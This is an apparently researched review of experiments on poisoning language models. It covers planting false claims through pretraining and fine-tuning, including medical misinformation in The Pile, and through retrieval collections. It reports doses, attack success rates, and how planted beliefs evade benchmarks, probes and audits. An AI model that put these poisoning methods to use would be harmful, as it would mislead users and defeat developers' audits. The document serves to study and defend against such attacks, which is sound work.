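Even the lowest dose involved a lot of repetition. A 1.3B model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% was about 520,000 tokens. If the training examples were roughly 50 tokens long, like the comments in the filtering tests, the dose came to about 10,000 short documents, and each of the 40 question-and-answer pairs appeared about 260 times. Someone posting a claim once or twice would have much less influence.

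At a poison share of 0.001%, the shift before tuning grew steadily with model size, from 3.0 points at 65M parameters to 11.2 at 1.3B. The largest model also had 20 times as much training text as the smallest, and therefore 20 times as much poison, so this growth doesn't by itself show that larger models are more easily poisoned. The table below converts the shares into approximate numbers of tokens and pairs up models trained on similar amounts of poison.

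| Poison tokens | Model | Share of corpus | Shift before tuning (points) | Shift after tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65M | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 280,000 | 709M | 0.001% | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 600,000 | 150M | 0.01% | +16.0 | +5.3 |
| 520,000 | 1.3B | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 2.6 million | 65M | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709M | 0.01% | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 6.0 million | 150M | 0.1% | +20.1 | +5.6 |
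| 5.2 million | 1.3B | 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |

In three of the four pairings, the two models' shifts before tuning were within two points of each other, even though the share of poison differed tenfold. In the fourth, the model with the lower share shifted almost five points less. The number of poison tokens therefore predicted the shift before tuning better than their share did, much as in the backdoor experiments.

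This is only weak evidence that a constant number of poisoned documents might work for claims. The model and corpus again grew together, and the largest corpus was still tiny by commercial standards. Brand preferences also face less competition than false facts, because the web contains plenty of opinions about Citroen and Renault but no single true answer that most documents repeat. In every pairing, the larger model kept less of the shift after tuning, which is reassuring if the trend continues in much larger models.

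The format of the poison made little difference before tuning. Graf and colleagues tried exchanges labeled "User" and "Assistant", exchanges labeled "Q" and "A", and plain text without labels. At a dose of 0.1%, each format shifted models of every size by 17 to 21 points. After tuning, the 1.3B model kept a shift of 2.6 points from the first format and 2.2 from the second, but no effect remained from plain text (−0.3 points).

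Plain text is the closest of the three formats to a semantically clean falsehood. Its effect may have faded because a tuned model receives users' questions in a chat layout, which looks more like the labelled formats than like plain text. But plain text had the largest effect of the three on the 65M model after tuning, at 9.0 points, so the layout can't fully explain the fading. Zhang and colleagues' poison, which persisted in chatbots of up to 7B, imitated chat transcripts. Neither study shows that plain false text at a low dose would persist in a large chatbot.

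### Medical misinformation in The Pile

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) used false claims that could cause serious harm. They had an OpenAI model write fake medical articles that contradicted accepted practice, and substituted these for part of The Pile, a popular training corpus. Most of The Pile's mentions of the medical terms in the study come from biomedical papers and abstracts, so the training data still contained a large amount of professional writing on the same topics.

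According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, the researchers first trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens, of which fake articles about general medicine, neurosurgery or medications made up 0.5% or 1%. For lower percentages, they switched to misinformation about vaccines and also trained models with 4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens.

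To judge harm, the researchers gave the models short openings to complete, such as the name of a medical concept followed by a word like "risks" or "treatment". Human reviewers then read hundreds of the completions and decided which were harmful, so the results depend on their judgement. The researchers compared the rates of harmful completions from poisoned and clean models.

The smallest dose with a statistically significant effect was 0.001%. In *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, Tangermann quotes the researchers as finding that one million poisoned tokens in 100 billion, or 2,000 articles, led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content. TechSpot reports that over 7 percent of the answers at this dose contained incorrect information. According to Carew, who summarised the study for physicians, the P value was 0.038, meaning that if the poison had no effect,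 a difference at least this large would still arise by chance about 4% of the time. That is fairly weak evidence, particularly since the researchers had tried several doses in search of the lowest one that worked. The effect may be real, but the result needs to be replicated before anyone treats 0.001% as a threshold.

TechSpot also quotes the researchers' estimate that poisoning Llama 2, a 70B model that Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. This assumes that the articles must make up the same share of the training data. If a constant number were enough, the original 2,000 would do. The comparison between 1.3B and 4B models can't show which assumption is right for a model more than 17 times as large as the 4B one.

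TechSpot reports that the poisoned models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the fake articles hadn't covered. A defender who tested only the topics the attacker had chosen might therefore underestimate the damage.

Alber and colleagues also tried to repair the poisoned 4B models. They told one model to follow the best medical evidence, gave it relevant research abstracts, and fine-tuned another on 16,407 medical questions with answers. None of these measures significantly reduced the harm, although a separate check of the models' output against a medical knowledge graph caught most harmful passages. The failed repairs are weak evidence about commercial chatbots, because these models had no instruction tuning and therefore had little ability to follow the advice or use the abstracts. In addition, two of the repairs targeted the model with the 0.001% dose, whose extra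 harm was already barely detectable.

The poisoned models matched clean ones on the benchmarks that researchers routinely use to evaluate medical models. One of these, MedQA, has 1,273 English test questions of the kind found in medical licensing exams. Such benchmarks cover medicine broadly, so only a few questions are likely to concern any particular poisoned topic. If ten MedQA questions did, and the poison turned five right answers into wrong ones, the score would fall by 0.4 percentage points, well within the random variation expected for a test of that size.

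The type of question also matters. In MedQA, a model chooses from a list of answers, whereas the reviewers judged text it wrote freely. PubMedQA, another benchmark, supplies the research abstract that contains the answer, so a model can do well without relying on what it learned in training. Models this small probably also guess at many exam questions, so poisoning could lower their scores only slightly. A good benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that a model is free of planted claims. Testers would be more likely to find them by asking open questions about specific drugs, vaccines and procedures, and having experts check the answers.

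## Experiments that train existing models further on false documents

Pretraining is expensive, so many researchers instead take a finished open model and train it further on false documents, much as a developer would update it. The original model usually gives the right answer, so the false documents have to overturn something it learned earlier. Researchers can also compare the model before and after this training to test whether an inspection would reveal the change. Most of these experiments use a very high proportion of false statements, a third or more of the new text.

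### Overturning simple facts

Churina and colleagues continued pretraining Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, at four sizes from 0.5B to 7B parameters. They paired 52 facts with plausible wrong answers, such as "tiger" instead of "cheetah" for the fastest animal. They produced many statements of both the right and wrong answers in the styles of news reports, encyclopedias, forums, social media and academic papers. The continued pretraining used only these statements. The poison ratio was the share of statements that gave the wrong answer.

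At a ratio of 10%, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% at a ratio of 50%, and to more than 55% at ratios of 90% and 100%, with a peak of about 64% in the 7B model. The paper's abstract gives over 55% for all ratios from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results support that figure only at 90% and 100%. At every ratio, typically 25–35% of answers were ambiguous.

These ratios describe a small corpus about only the tested facts, so they can't be compared with the doses of 0.001% or 0.1% in pretraining experiments. A ratio of 10% means that one in ten statements about the fastest animal named the tiger, so it corresponds to q, the previous section's term for the planted share of the relevant text. The models' answers roughly followed the balance of true and false statements in the new text. If 30% of answers were ambiguous, false answers made up about 10% of the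 rest at a ratio of 10%, and about 43% at a ratio of 50%. The much larger body of true text from the original pretraining did little to reduce false answers further, at least when no unrelated text was mixed in with the new statements.

The share of wrong preferences stayed level over long stretches of training and then jumped. With entirely false text, a shift was visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. Churina and colleagues put this at roughly 100,000 tokens, but at their stated 1,024 tokens per step, it would be about a million. A developer who tested a model partway through an update might therefore find nothing wrong shortly before many answers flipped.

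Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised or time-specific ones. This is surprising, since the original training text presumably repeated the common facts more often. The pattern is based on only 52 facts, so it may not hold more widely.

The researchers also looked for where in the model the false answer gained its advantage. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and a technique called the logit lens converts the activity at each layer into a provisional answer. At poison ratios of 50% or more, the false answer gained its advantage mainly in the late layers (25–36 in the 3B model). The researchers also used activation patching, which replaced the poisoned model's activity at one layer with the clean model's activity for the same question. This restored the preference for the truth in up to 56.8% of cases, but worked less well where the preference for the false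 answer was stronger.

Patching helps explain how a false belief works, but it isn't a practical repair. Someone who has the clean model and already knows which question to ask can simply compare the two models' answers.

### Planting more detailed claims

AI safety researchers often want a test model with a known false belief. One way to make one is synthetic document finetuning: a language model writes thousands of documents that treat a false claim as true, and researchers train a chatbot to predict their text. Slocum and colleagues used this method to find out how deep such a belief goes. They mostly worked with Llama 3.3, a 70B model from Meta, and 24 false claims in four groups:

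- obviously false claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air
- false accounts of events before the model's training data ended, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson refusing to join the LIV tour in 2022
- false accounts of events after that date, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025

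The researchers tried 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. With 10,000 documents, the models gave the false version of most subtle claims and earlier events when asked directly, but belief in the obviously false claims kept growing with more documents.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a 14B Qwen model, with 10,000 synthetic documents and six false claims. One claim was that Twitter had reversed its name change to X after 14 days. The experiment reproduced earlier results for five of the six claims. The model's belief in the claims stopped growing after about a third of the training, or roughly 3,300 synthetic documents.

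These doses are 8 to 40 times the 250 documents that installed a backdoor during pretraining, but the settings are very different. In Slocum and colleagues' main experiments, half of the documents were about a single claim and half were ordinary web pages. The same documents might have less effect if a developer scattered them through an update of billions of tokens. When the researchers trained a 1.7B model on 8,000 false documents and mixed in more web text, the belief remained, which is a little evidence against that possibility. However, they didn't test anything close to the dilution of a real corpus.

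The researchers could partly predict which false claims the model would absorb. Before training it on the false documents, they measured the probability it gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. This probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most of their measures. A developer with a limited testing budget could use it to pick out the false claims that a model would most easily absorb.

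In one experiment, every document began with a notice saying that it was synthetic and would make a model believe something false. The notice weakened the models' belief in obviously false claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones, even though the models easily recognised the documents as false when asked. Developers therefore can't rely on a warning at the top of a document to stop a model from learning the document's claims. Changing the people and institutions named from invented to well-known ones, or removing them, made no difference.

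### How deep the planted beliefs go

Slocum and colleagues tested depth in three ways, one of which was generalisation to tasks where the claim mattered only indirectly, like the oven code and bakery budgets described earlier. The models usually acted on the false claim unless it was obviously false. They also repeated the claims in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. The false claims transferred less well in Churina and colleagues' poisoned models, which gave more ambiguous answers in Russian than in English.

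Robustness means the belief survives a challenge. The researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and asked them to reason from first principles, which lowered belief only slightly. A second language model then argued against the claim over four turns, and the poisoned models often defended it with details from the false documents. When the researchers showed a poisoned model text containing the claim and asked what was wrong with it, the model usually missed the error unless the claim was one of the least plausible. The gravity model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false in someone else's text.

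Letting a 32B reasoning model deliberate for up to 1,200 tokens had a negligible effect, and the model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Asking a model to check its own beliefs is therefore a poor way to audit them.

The researchers used linear probes, simple classifiers that separate true statements from false ones based on a model's internal activity. They trained the standard probes on ordinary facts, then applied them to the planted claims. Except when the planted claims were obviously false, the probes mostly classified the false versions as true and the true versions as false.

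A stricter probe did better. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true claims in an 8B model, then trained probes on the model's internal activity for these claims and for 20 facts they hadn't planted. They tested each topic with a probe that hadn't been trained on it. The probes caught most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the original training data and three of the five about earlier events. Training them also required known planted falsehoods, which a defender wouldn't normally have. Some of their success may have come from detecting quirks of the synthetic text rather than falsity.

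More plausible claims were thus easier to plant and harder to find inside the model. Across several model families ranging from 1B to 72B parameters, training instilled the planted claims at least as strongly in larger models as in smaller ones.

### From a false answer to a wrong decision

Tian and Rizoiu used a game called Guess the Capital to test whether a model that names the wrong capital might still act on the right one. They trained eight models, from 0.5B to 48B parameters, on short sentences about capitals. For selected countries, each model received 1,000 sentences with a false capital, such as Berlin for France, and a matched control received the same number with the true one. For the two smallest models, the false sentences made up about 35% of the training tokens. They outnumbered the remaining true sentences about the same countries by roughly two to one.

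Each game has eight city cards, including the true and false capitals. The model never sees the full set. It answers seven questions from memory, each asking whether the country's capital is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the answers. Any two cards differ on four of the seven questions, so the rule can correct one wrong answer. The rule can pick Berlin over Paris only if the model's answers fit Berlin on at least three of the four questions where the two cards differ, or on two if a tie-break also favours Berlin.

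The poisoned models assigned a higher probability to the false capital than to the true one in 95.8–100% of cases. In the game, however, they picked the false capital only 2.7–21.3% of the time, 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often than the controls.

The rules of the game explain part of this gap. When a question separated the two capitals, the poisoned 0.5B model favoured the false side in 42.4% of games. If each of the four separating questions independently had that chance, at least three would go the wrong way about 21% of the time:

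4 × 0.424³ × 0.576 + 0.424⁴ ≈ 0.21

The model picked the false capital in 21.3% of games. But the rules don't explain why a model that always preferred Berlin in a direct comparison favoured the side with Berlin less than half the time when the question listed four cities. The false sentences had evidently changed the model's answers to direct comparisons much more than its answers to four-city questions.

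Models also sometimes chose the false capital in a game even though they preferred the true one when tested directly. With 500 false sentences per country, the 0.5B and 1.5B models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so those facts would have passed a direct test. These cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the 0.5B model's choice switched from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of 18 for the 1.5B model. Between two clean models, such switches occurred in an average of 3 and 1.5 games, respectively.

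The probabilities show how a model could pass the test and still change its decisions. For the facts that passed in the 0.5B model, the true capital was originally about 100 million times as probable per token as the false one, but only about 1.2 times as probable after the false training. A test that records only which answer ranks first cannot distinguish these two situations. Auditors would learn more by recording the size of the advantage and comparing it with that of an earlier version of the model.

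Many of the wrong decisions didn't involve the false capital. Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, picked the right card in 88.1% of games after true training but only 61.7% after false training, a fall of 26.4 points. Choices of the false capital rose by 10.3 points, and most of the other wrong picks were unrelated cities. When some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the combination can point to a third card. Someone who saw only the final decision might not connect it with the planted claim.

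The wording of a request can also bring out a falsehood that otherwise stays hidden. One poisoned 1.5B model answered "euro" when asked only for the currency of France's capital, but gave London and the pound sterling when asked to name the capital first. Only four questions met the conditions for this comparison, too few to estimate how often this happens.

### Training on the bushfire posts

Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model, the 1.5B version of Qwen2.5 according to the paper's appendix, on the Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires. They inserted 100 passages of the posts into ordinary text. These false passages made up 1.76% of the tokens, a much lower share than in the capital experiment. They trained other models on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text only. They ran the training three times per condition and asked 12 questions after each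 run, which gave 36 answers per condition.

Of the 36 answers from the models trained on the false posts, 15 stated that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts. Ten of the 12 questions didn't mention arson, and these produced 13 of the 15 statements. Requests for a public briefing produced the claim most often, in seven of nine answers. The result varied between runs, from 2 to 8 of 12 answers, and it concerns one family of claims in one small model.

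Seven of the 15 false answers gave the figure in the posts, 183. Others gave 13 or 133 as the number of people arrested for arson. An audit that searched the model's answers for 183 would have missed the other eight false answers.

To separate the effect of the number from that of the legal wording, the researchers wrote new passages that varied the two independently. They trained three models on each combination and asked each model four questions, so each percentage is a share of 12 answers.

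| Number in the passages | Legal wording in the passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charges for alleged deliberate fires | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | Arrests for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 | Charges for alleged deliberate fires | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 | Arrests for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

The models learned the false legal claim from the arrest wording even when the number was correct, and they learned the false number separately. Checking only the number would therefore miss the error in a passage that says police arrested 24 people for arson. A fact-checker would have to check both the number and the described police action against the official announcement.

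The exact false number also became less common during training, but its effect remained. In a separate set of questions, replies giving exactly 183 fell from 22 of 48 early in training to 3 of 48 at the end. Many became 133, which is still far too high. The researchers checked each reply against two cut-offs, 50 and 100 people charged, both of which are above the true figure of 24. Wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. They also rose with neutral training, from 55 to 68, so the posts caused only some of the errors.

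### Correcting the model

Further training doesn't necessarily remove a planted claim. Tian and Rizoiu took models poisoned with false capitals and continued training them on geography sentences that didn't mention the affected countries. The number of answers beginning with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. By contrast, the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted slowly weakened during training on clean text.

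Training on the true capitals worked much better in direct tests. In one experiment where false sentences had completely replaced the true ones, the corrected models preferred the true capital in 96.4–100% of comparisons. But they picked the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Clean models that received the same corrective training scored 88.4%.

The corrected models had largely lost the ability to say whether a capital was in a list of cities. They rarely chose the false capital, so the planted belief wasn't causing their wrong decisions. When the true sentences had instead remained in the training text beside the false ones, game accuracy after correction was 82.7%, down from 88.8%. Both experiments used a 1.5B model and three training runs, so they show that a model can give the corrected answer and still be damaged, but not how common this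 is.

Correct information can also help, but only while it is in the prompt. When the researchers explained the correct distinctions between the police categories, the bushfire models no longer asserted arson arrests in any of the 12 answers, though three answers still gave a wrong number of charges.

### Using an earlier model as a detector

The probes in the Slocum experiments were used to test for a general difference between truth and falsehood. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger looked instead for signs of doubt. They used a Jacobian lens, which identifies the words that activity in a model's middle layers makes more likely in the output. They placed a fact in the prompt, read the model's state just after it, and counted how many of the top ten words expressed falsity, such as "wrong", "mistaken" or a Chinese equivalent.

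The original model was an 8B version of Qwen3. The researchers trained 25 copies of it, each on 10,000 synthetic documents about one false fact. The table gives the average number of falsity words in the top ten.

| Model | Fact in the prompt | Falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Trained on one false fact | The same false fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on one false fact | False facts from the other models | 0.324 |

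After a model trained on a false fact, its internal activity showed no more sign of falsehood for that fact than the original model's did for true facts. An auditor who looks for such signs in a poisoned model is therefore unlikely to find the planted claim. The original model's activity did mark the same kind of fact as false, which suggests that developers should keep earlier versions to check what a new version has learned. They could run the new model's answers, or claims from the new documents, through the old model and examine those it marks as false.

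The earlier model can still be useful if it has learned some other falsehoods. Models that had trained on one false fact still marked others as false, although less strongly than the original did. But if the planted claim was also in the earlier model's pretraining data, that model would probably treat it as true and fail to detect it. A model from another company might not help either, since many developers use text from Common Crawl.

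New information is harder to check with an old model. Developers update models largely because the world has changed, and an accurate report of an unexpected election result may contradict what the old model learned. The old model may also lack the information needed to detect a false claim about a recent event. It can therefore help select claims for checking, but someone still has to compare them with a reliable source.

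The table doesn't show how well the method would work on real documents. The prompts contained short, explicit statements, whereas a planted claim may be one clause in a long article. The false facts ranged from absurd to subtle, and a high average could hide weak results on the subtle ones. The method would be more practical for checking a few thousand answers that changed between two versions of a model than for screening a pretraining corpus, where it would raise too many false alarms.

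Most of Sutradhar and Roger's paper is about a different problem, training a single model to accept any false fact that someone puts in its prompt. Their figures for 1 to 500 documents per fact, mentioned in the previous section, measure belief in new facts supplied in the prompt, so they don't show how many documents it takes to plant a claim.

### What a model audit can find

Auditors usually look for a backdoor by searching for its trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors to test whether a defender could recover the trigger from a model's weights, knowing the kind of bad behaviour to look for but without any training data. A planted false claim has no trigger, so the auditor's main difficulty is choosing the right subject to ask about.

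General benchmarks are a poor way to detect false claims that a model has learned, as Alber and colleagues found with medical exams. Tian and Rizoiu trained a 9B model on documents that placed the spleen on the right side of the body, and a matched model on documents with the correct location. The poisoned model preferred the wrong location in all 12 of their direct tests. On MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it scored 69.35%, compared with 69.56% for the matched model. Only six of the questions mention the spleen. Two are about its location, and the poisoned model answered both correctly.

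The original model had scored 77.35%. Further training on false documents lowered the score, but training on true documents lowered it almost as much. Without the matched model trained on true documents, an auditor could have attributed the whole drop to poisoning.

Poisoning sometimes lowers a model's benchmark scores, which can give an auditor a reason to investigate. Churina and colleagues' poisoned models did much worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, whereas training on true statements had only a modest effect. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, mostly stayed stable.

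Some tests don't require the auditor to guess what the planted claim is about. Slocum and colleagues asked their models whether they had any surprising or unconventional beliefs, and the answers often included the planted claim. This seems to have worked because the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do. The question might not work as well for a planted claim written in matter-of-fact prose.

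The researchers also compared the internal activity of a 1.7B model before and after training on the false documents, using 2,000 samples of unrelated web text. When they converted the average difference into words, many of the words related to the planted claim. A developer who has kept the earlier model could use this comparison to look for planted claims. But the signal weakened when the researchers used fewer false documents or mixed in more ordinary text. A routine update covers thousands of subjects, so a small planted claim would probably be much harder to detect.

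Sutradhar and Roger found another side effect when they asked models whether various people, places and things were real, including some the researchers had invented, such as a mineral called orrenite and a river called the Ondari. The original model gave an average probability of 0.8% that the invented ones were real. The models trained on a single false fact gave 34.3%, and were no less confident about real things. An auditor could run this test without knowing the planted claim, but it wouldn't identify the claim and might also give a positive result after harmless training on unfamiliar subjects. Nobody has shown that it works at the low doses an outsider could realistically achieve.

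### Tracing a belief to its source

When an audit reveals a suspicious answer, the developer can try to find the documents that caused it. Training data attribution methods rank documents by their likely influence on an answer. Simple versions search for similar text, while others estimate how training on each document changed the model. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) points out that real corpora have no record of which documents caused a behaviour, so researchers have to add known problem documents and check whether a method ranks them near the top.

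In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) continued pretraining nine open models on FakeWiki, a collection of invented encyclopedia-style articles. They then asked the models questions and tried to identify the article that supported each answer. The collection includes decoy articles on the same topics with the crucial facts removed, so a search for similar words can easily lead to the wrong one. On average, the researchers' method placed 52.2% of the right articles among its top ten candidates, compared with 37.3% for the best search method.

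That is useful if a person can read ten documents for each suspicious answer, but it would miss the source nearly half the time. The search would also be harder in a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens, where thousands of documents may repeat a claim and each may have only a small influence. Outsiders usually can't attempt it because most commercial developers don't publish their training data.

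Different attribution methods can also give different results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that any one type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick the one that supports the conclusion they want. Before removing a document or accusing its publisher, a developer would need to read it, check its claims against other evidence and, where possible, retrain a model without it to see whether the false answer disappears.

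## Experiments that plant documents in retrieval collections

Misleading a system that looks up its answers takes far fewer poisoned documents than misleading a model through its training. In retrieval-augmented generation, the retriever gives the language model (the reader) only the k passages that best match the question, where k is often five. The reader never receives the other passages, even if millions of them contradict a planted claim.

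### The retrieved poisoned share

The dose that matters is therefore the share of poison among the passages the reader receives. Li, Guo and Xu (2027), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, a paper written in 2026 for a 2027 conference, define it as

ρ = m / k

where m is the number of poisoned passages in the top k. Suppose someone plants three passages supporting the same false answer in a collection of a million, and the system retrieves five. The planted passages make up 0.0003% of the collection, but if the retriever picks all three, they make up 60% of what the reader sees. The other two passages are in the minority even if both are true.

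Li and colleagues found that planted passages are often retrieved. They used questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches that Wikipedia can answer, and had a language model write three false encyclopedia-style passages for each. At least one planted passage reached the top five results for 94.1% of questions, and all three did for 52.9%. The remaining 41.2% had one or two, so on average between 40% and 48% of the passages given to the reader model were planted.

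### The first experiments, with five documents per question

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack of this kind. The researchers used three question sets: Natural Questions; HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts; and MS MARCO, which uses web pages from Microsoft's Bing. The collections held 2.7 million to 8.8 million passages. For each of 100 questions per set, the researchers picked a false answer and planted five passages supporting it. Google's PaLM 2 gave the false answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO.

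Because there were five planted passages and the reader received only the top five results, planted passages made up 89% to 100% of those results on average. The researchers also tested smaller numbers of planted passages, as did Li and colleagues, who kept the question and the true passages the same while varying how many planted ones the reader received. The table shows how often the reader gave the false answer.

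| Planted passages in the top five | Zou: Natural Questions | Zou: HotpotQA | Zou: MS MARCO | Li: Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | 6.4% |
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% | 48.4% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% | 54.3% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% | 57.8% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% | – |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | – |

One planted passage produced the false answer about half the time. Adding more passages kept raising the success rate, but it did not jump when planted passages became the majority. In the Li experiment, the second and third passages together raised the rate by only nine points.

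### Being retrieved and being believed

Zou and colleagues set out two conditions for a planted passage. It must rank among the top k for the question, and it must lead the reader to the false answer. Roughly,

P(false answer) ≈ P(retrieved) × P(believed, if retrieved)

The researchers tested passages that met only one condition. Texts that matched the question but made no false claim filled the top five retrieval results, yet the language model gave the chosen false answer only 2% to 6% of the time.

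The passages in the main experiment contained text that served only to match the question, so they weren't quite semantically clean falsehoods. When the researchers planted the false statements alone, success was still 100% on HotpotQA but fell to 69% on Natural Questions and 57% on MS MARCO, mainly because the retriever selected fewer of the planted passages. On MS MARCO, the plain passages made up only 36% of the top five results, compared with 89% for the full versions. These lower figures are the better guide to clean falsehoods, though they still come from planting five passages per question.

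### Attacks with a single document

Later researchers considered planting five documents per question unrealistic. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined the passages normally retrieved for 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. For most of them, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer. A single planted passage may therefore compete with only one or two that support the correct answer.

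They then planted one text per question. One version followed a fixed template, which a filter could look for, and the other had been rewritten by a language model as ordinary prose. Both worked about equally well. *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025), *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) also tested single documents. The ranges below cover different models and sets of questions, without any added defence.

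| Experiment | Passages the reader received | Readers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 5 | Four OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | 84–98% |
| Chang and colleagues | 5 | Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 | 74–90% |
| Lu and colleagues | 5 | Four models with 4B to 8B parameters | 61–91% |
| Yu and colleagues | 10 | DeepSeek-Chat | 8–62% |

The first three experiments tested new attacks, whereas Yu and colleagues tested a defence and used an undefended system for comparison. Attacks on that system succeeded 27.5% of the time on average, well below the highest rates in the other experiments. The study's design may partly explain the difference. A planted document made up only 10% of what the answering model received, and an attack counted as successful only if a second model judged that the answer endorsed the false claim. The number of passages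 can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang, Chen and colleagues found similar success rates with 5 and 30 passages. The planted documents also differed. The Yu results vary between experiments within the same paper, which gives rates of 62%, 54% and 43% for DeepSeek-Chat on SciFact, a set of scientific claims.

An attacker might also change a document that is already in the collection. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, tested this on GraphRAG, a type of system that uses a language model to turn the whole collection into a network of facts before anyone asks a question. Changing 48 of 94,496 words produced the intended false answer in 93.1% of targeted cases. Each source was a single long text, such as *The Little Prince* or a Wikipedia article on the 2007–2008 financial crisis. In a collection of millions of documents, the system would have far more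 passages to draw on besides the edited one.

These attacks used one to five documents per question. By comparison, Souly and colleagues used 250 to install a backdoor in pretraining, and Slocum and colleagues used 2,000 to 10,000 to plant beliefs. But a document in a search index has a much narrower effect than a belief trained into a model. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 other questions, the retriever returned planted passages for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed.

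### When the reader already knows the answer

Chang and colleagues tested how well a reader's own knowledge protects it from false documents. They chose 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without any documents. They then replaced the correct answer in real documents with a wrong one, which produced something close to a semantically clean falsehood. They gave each reader a mix of altered and authentic documents, and also tried altered documents reworked to seem more authoritative. The table shows how often the readers gave the false answer.

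| Share of documents that were authentic | GPT-3.5, plain | GPT-4, plain | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, reworked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.6% | 41.1% | 17.9% | 55.5% |
| 67% | 14.5% | 16.2% | 7.6% | 43.5% |
| 75% | 7.6% | 16.8% | 2.5% | 46.1% |

With three authentic documents for every altered one, GPT-4o almost always gave the right answer. A plain false statement is a weak attack when the model has learned the truth and the other documents support it. The reworked documents, which had invented signs of authority, removed most of that protection, and adding authentic documents restored little of it. Checking who really published a document might catch the ones that misled the model.

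The Yu results fit this pattern. DeepSeek-Chat endorsed 62% of the false claims on SciFact but only 8.2% on Natural Questions, perhaps because it could already answer more of the everyday questions. The two sets differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

None of these experiments measured how success changes as the false answer becomes less plausible. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 choose false answers at random, and some were quite implausible. GPT-4 still repeated the claim that diamond is the most stable mineral at the Earth's surface (the correct answer is quartz). Models sometimes did not simply repeat a false claim when the passage itself undermined it. One planted passage set its claim about the composer of *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe, and GPT-4 answered that John Williams wrote the music there but Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it in reality.

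The automatic scoring counted that answer as a success because it contained the name "John Williams". When the researchers checked GPT-4's answers to the Natural Questions by hand, the success rate fell from 97% to 92%. The error is small here, but it could be larger for systems that discuss conflicting sources at length.

### How realistic the experiments are

In all the question-answering attacks in the table of single-document experiments, the attacker knew the question in advance. The exact wording mattered fairly little. Rephrasing the questions lowered success by 6 to 12 points for Zou and colleagues, and by at most 6 for Chang and colleagues. An attacker would still have to guess what people will ask about. Three rounds of related discussion before the question made more difference, lowering the success rate against GPT-3.5 from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 74% to 54% on MS MARCO.

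Some designs made retrieval too easy. Li and colleagues' main experiment didn't put the planted passages in the collection. A keyword search first picked 50 candidates from the clean collection, and the researchers added the three planted passages to that list before a second program chose the top five. The planted passages therefore skipped the first search. In a separate test, the researchers put them in the collection and made them go through both stages:

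| | Added to the candidate list | Placed in the collection |
|---|---|---|
| At least one in the top five | 94.1% | 76.6% |
| All three in the top five | 52.9% | 19.9% |
| False answers when at least one was in the top five | 57.6% | 51.3% |

Multiplying the first and last rows gives a success rate of about 54% for the easier design and 39% for the more realistic one. The headline figure of 52.9% for a planted majority is more than twice the rate from a complete search.

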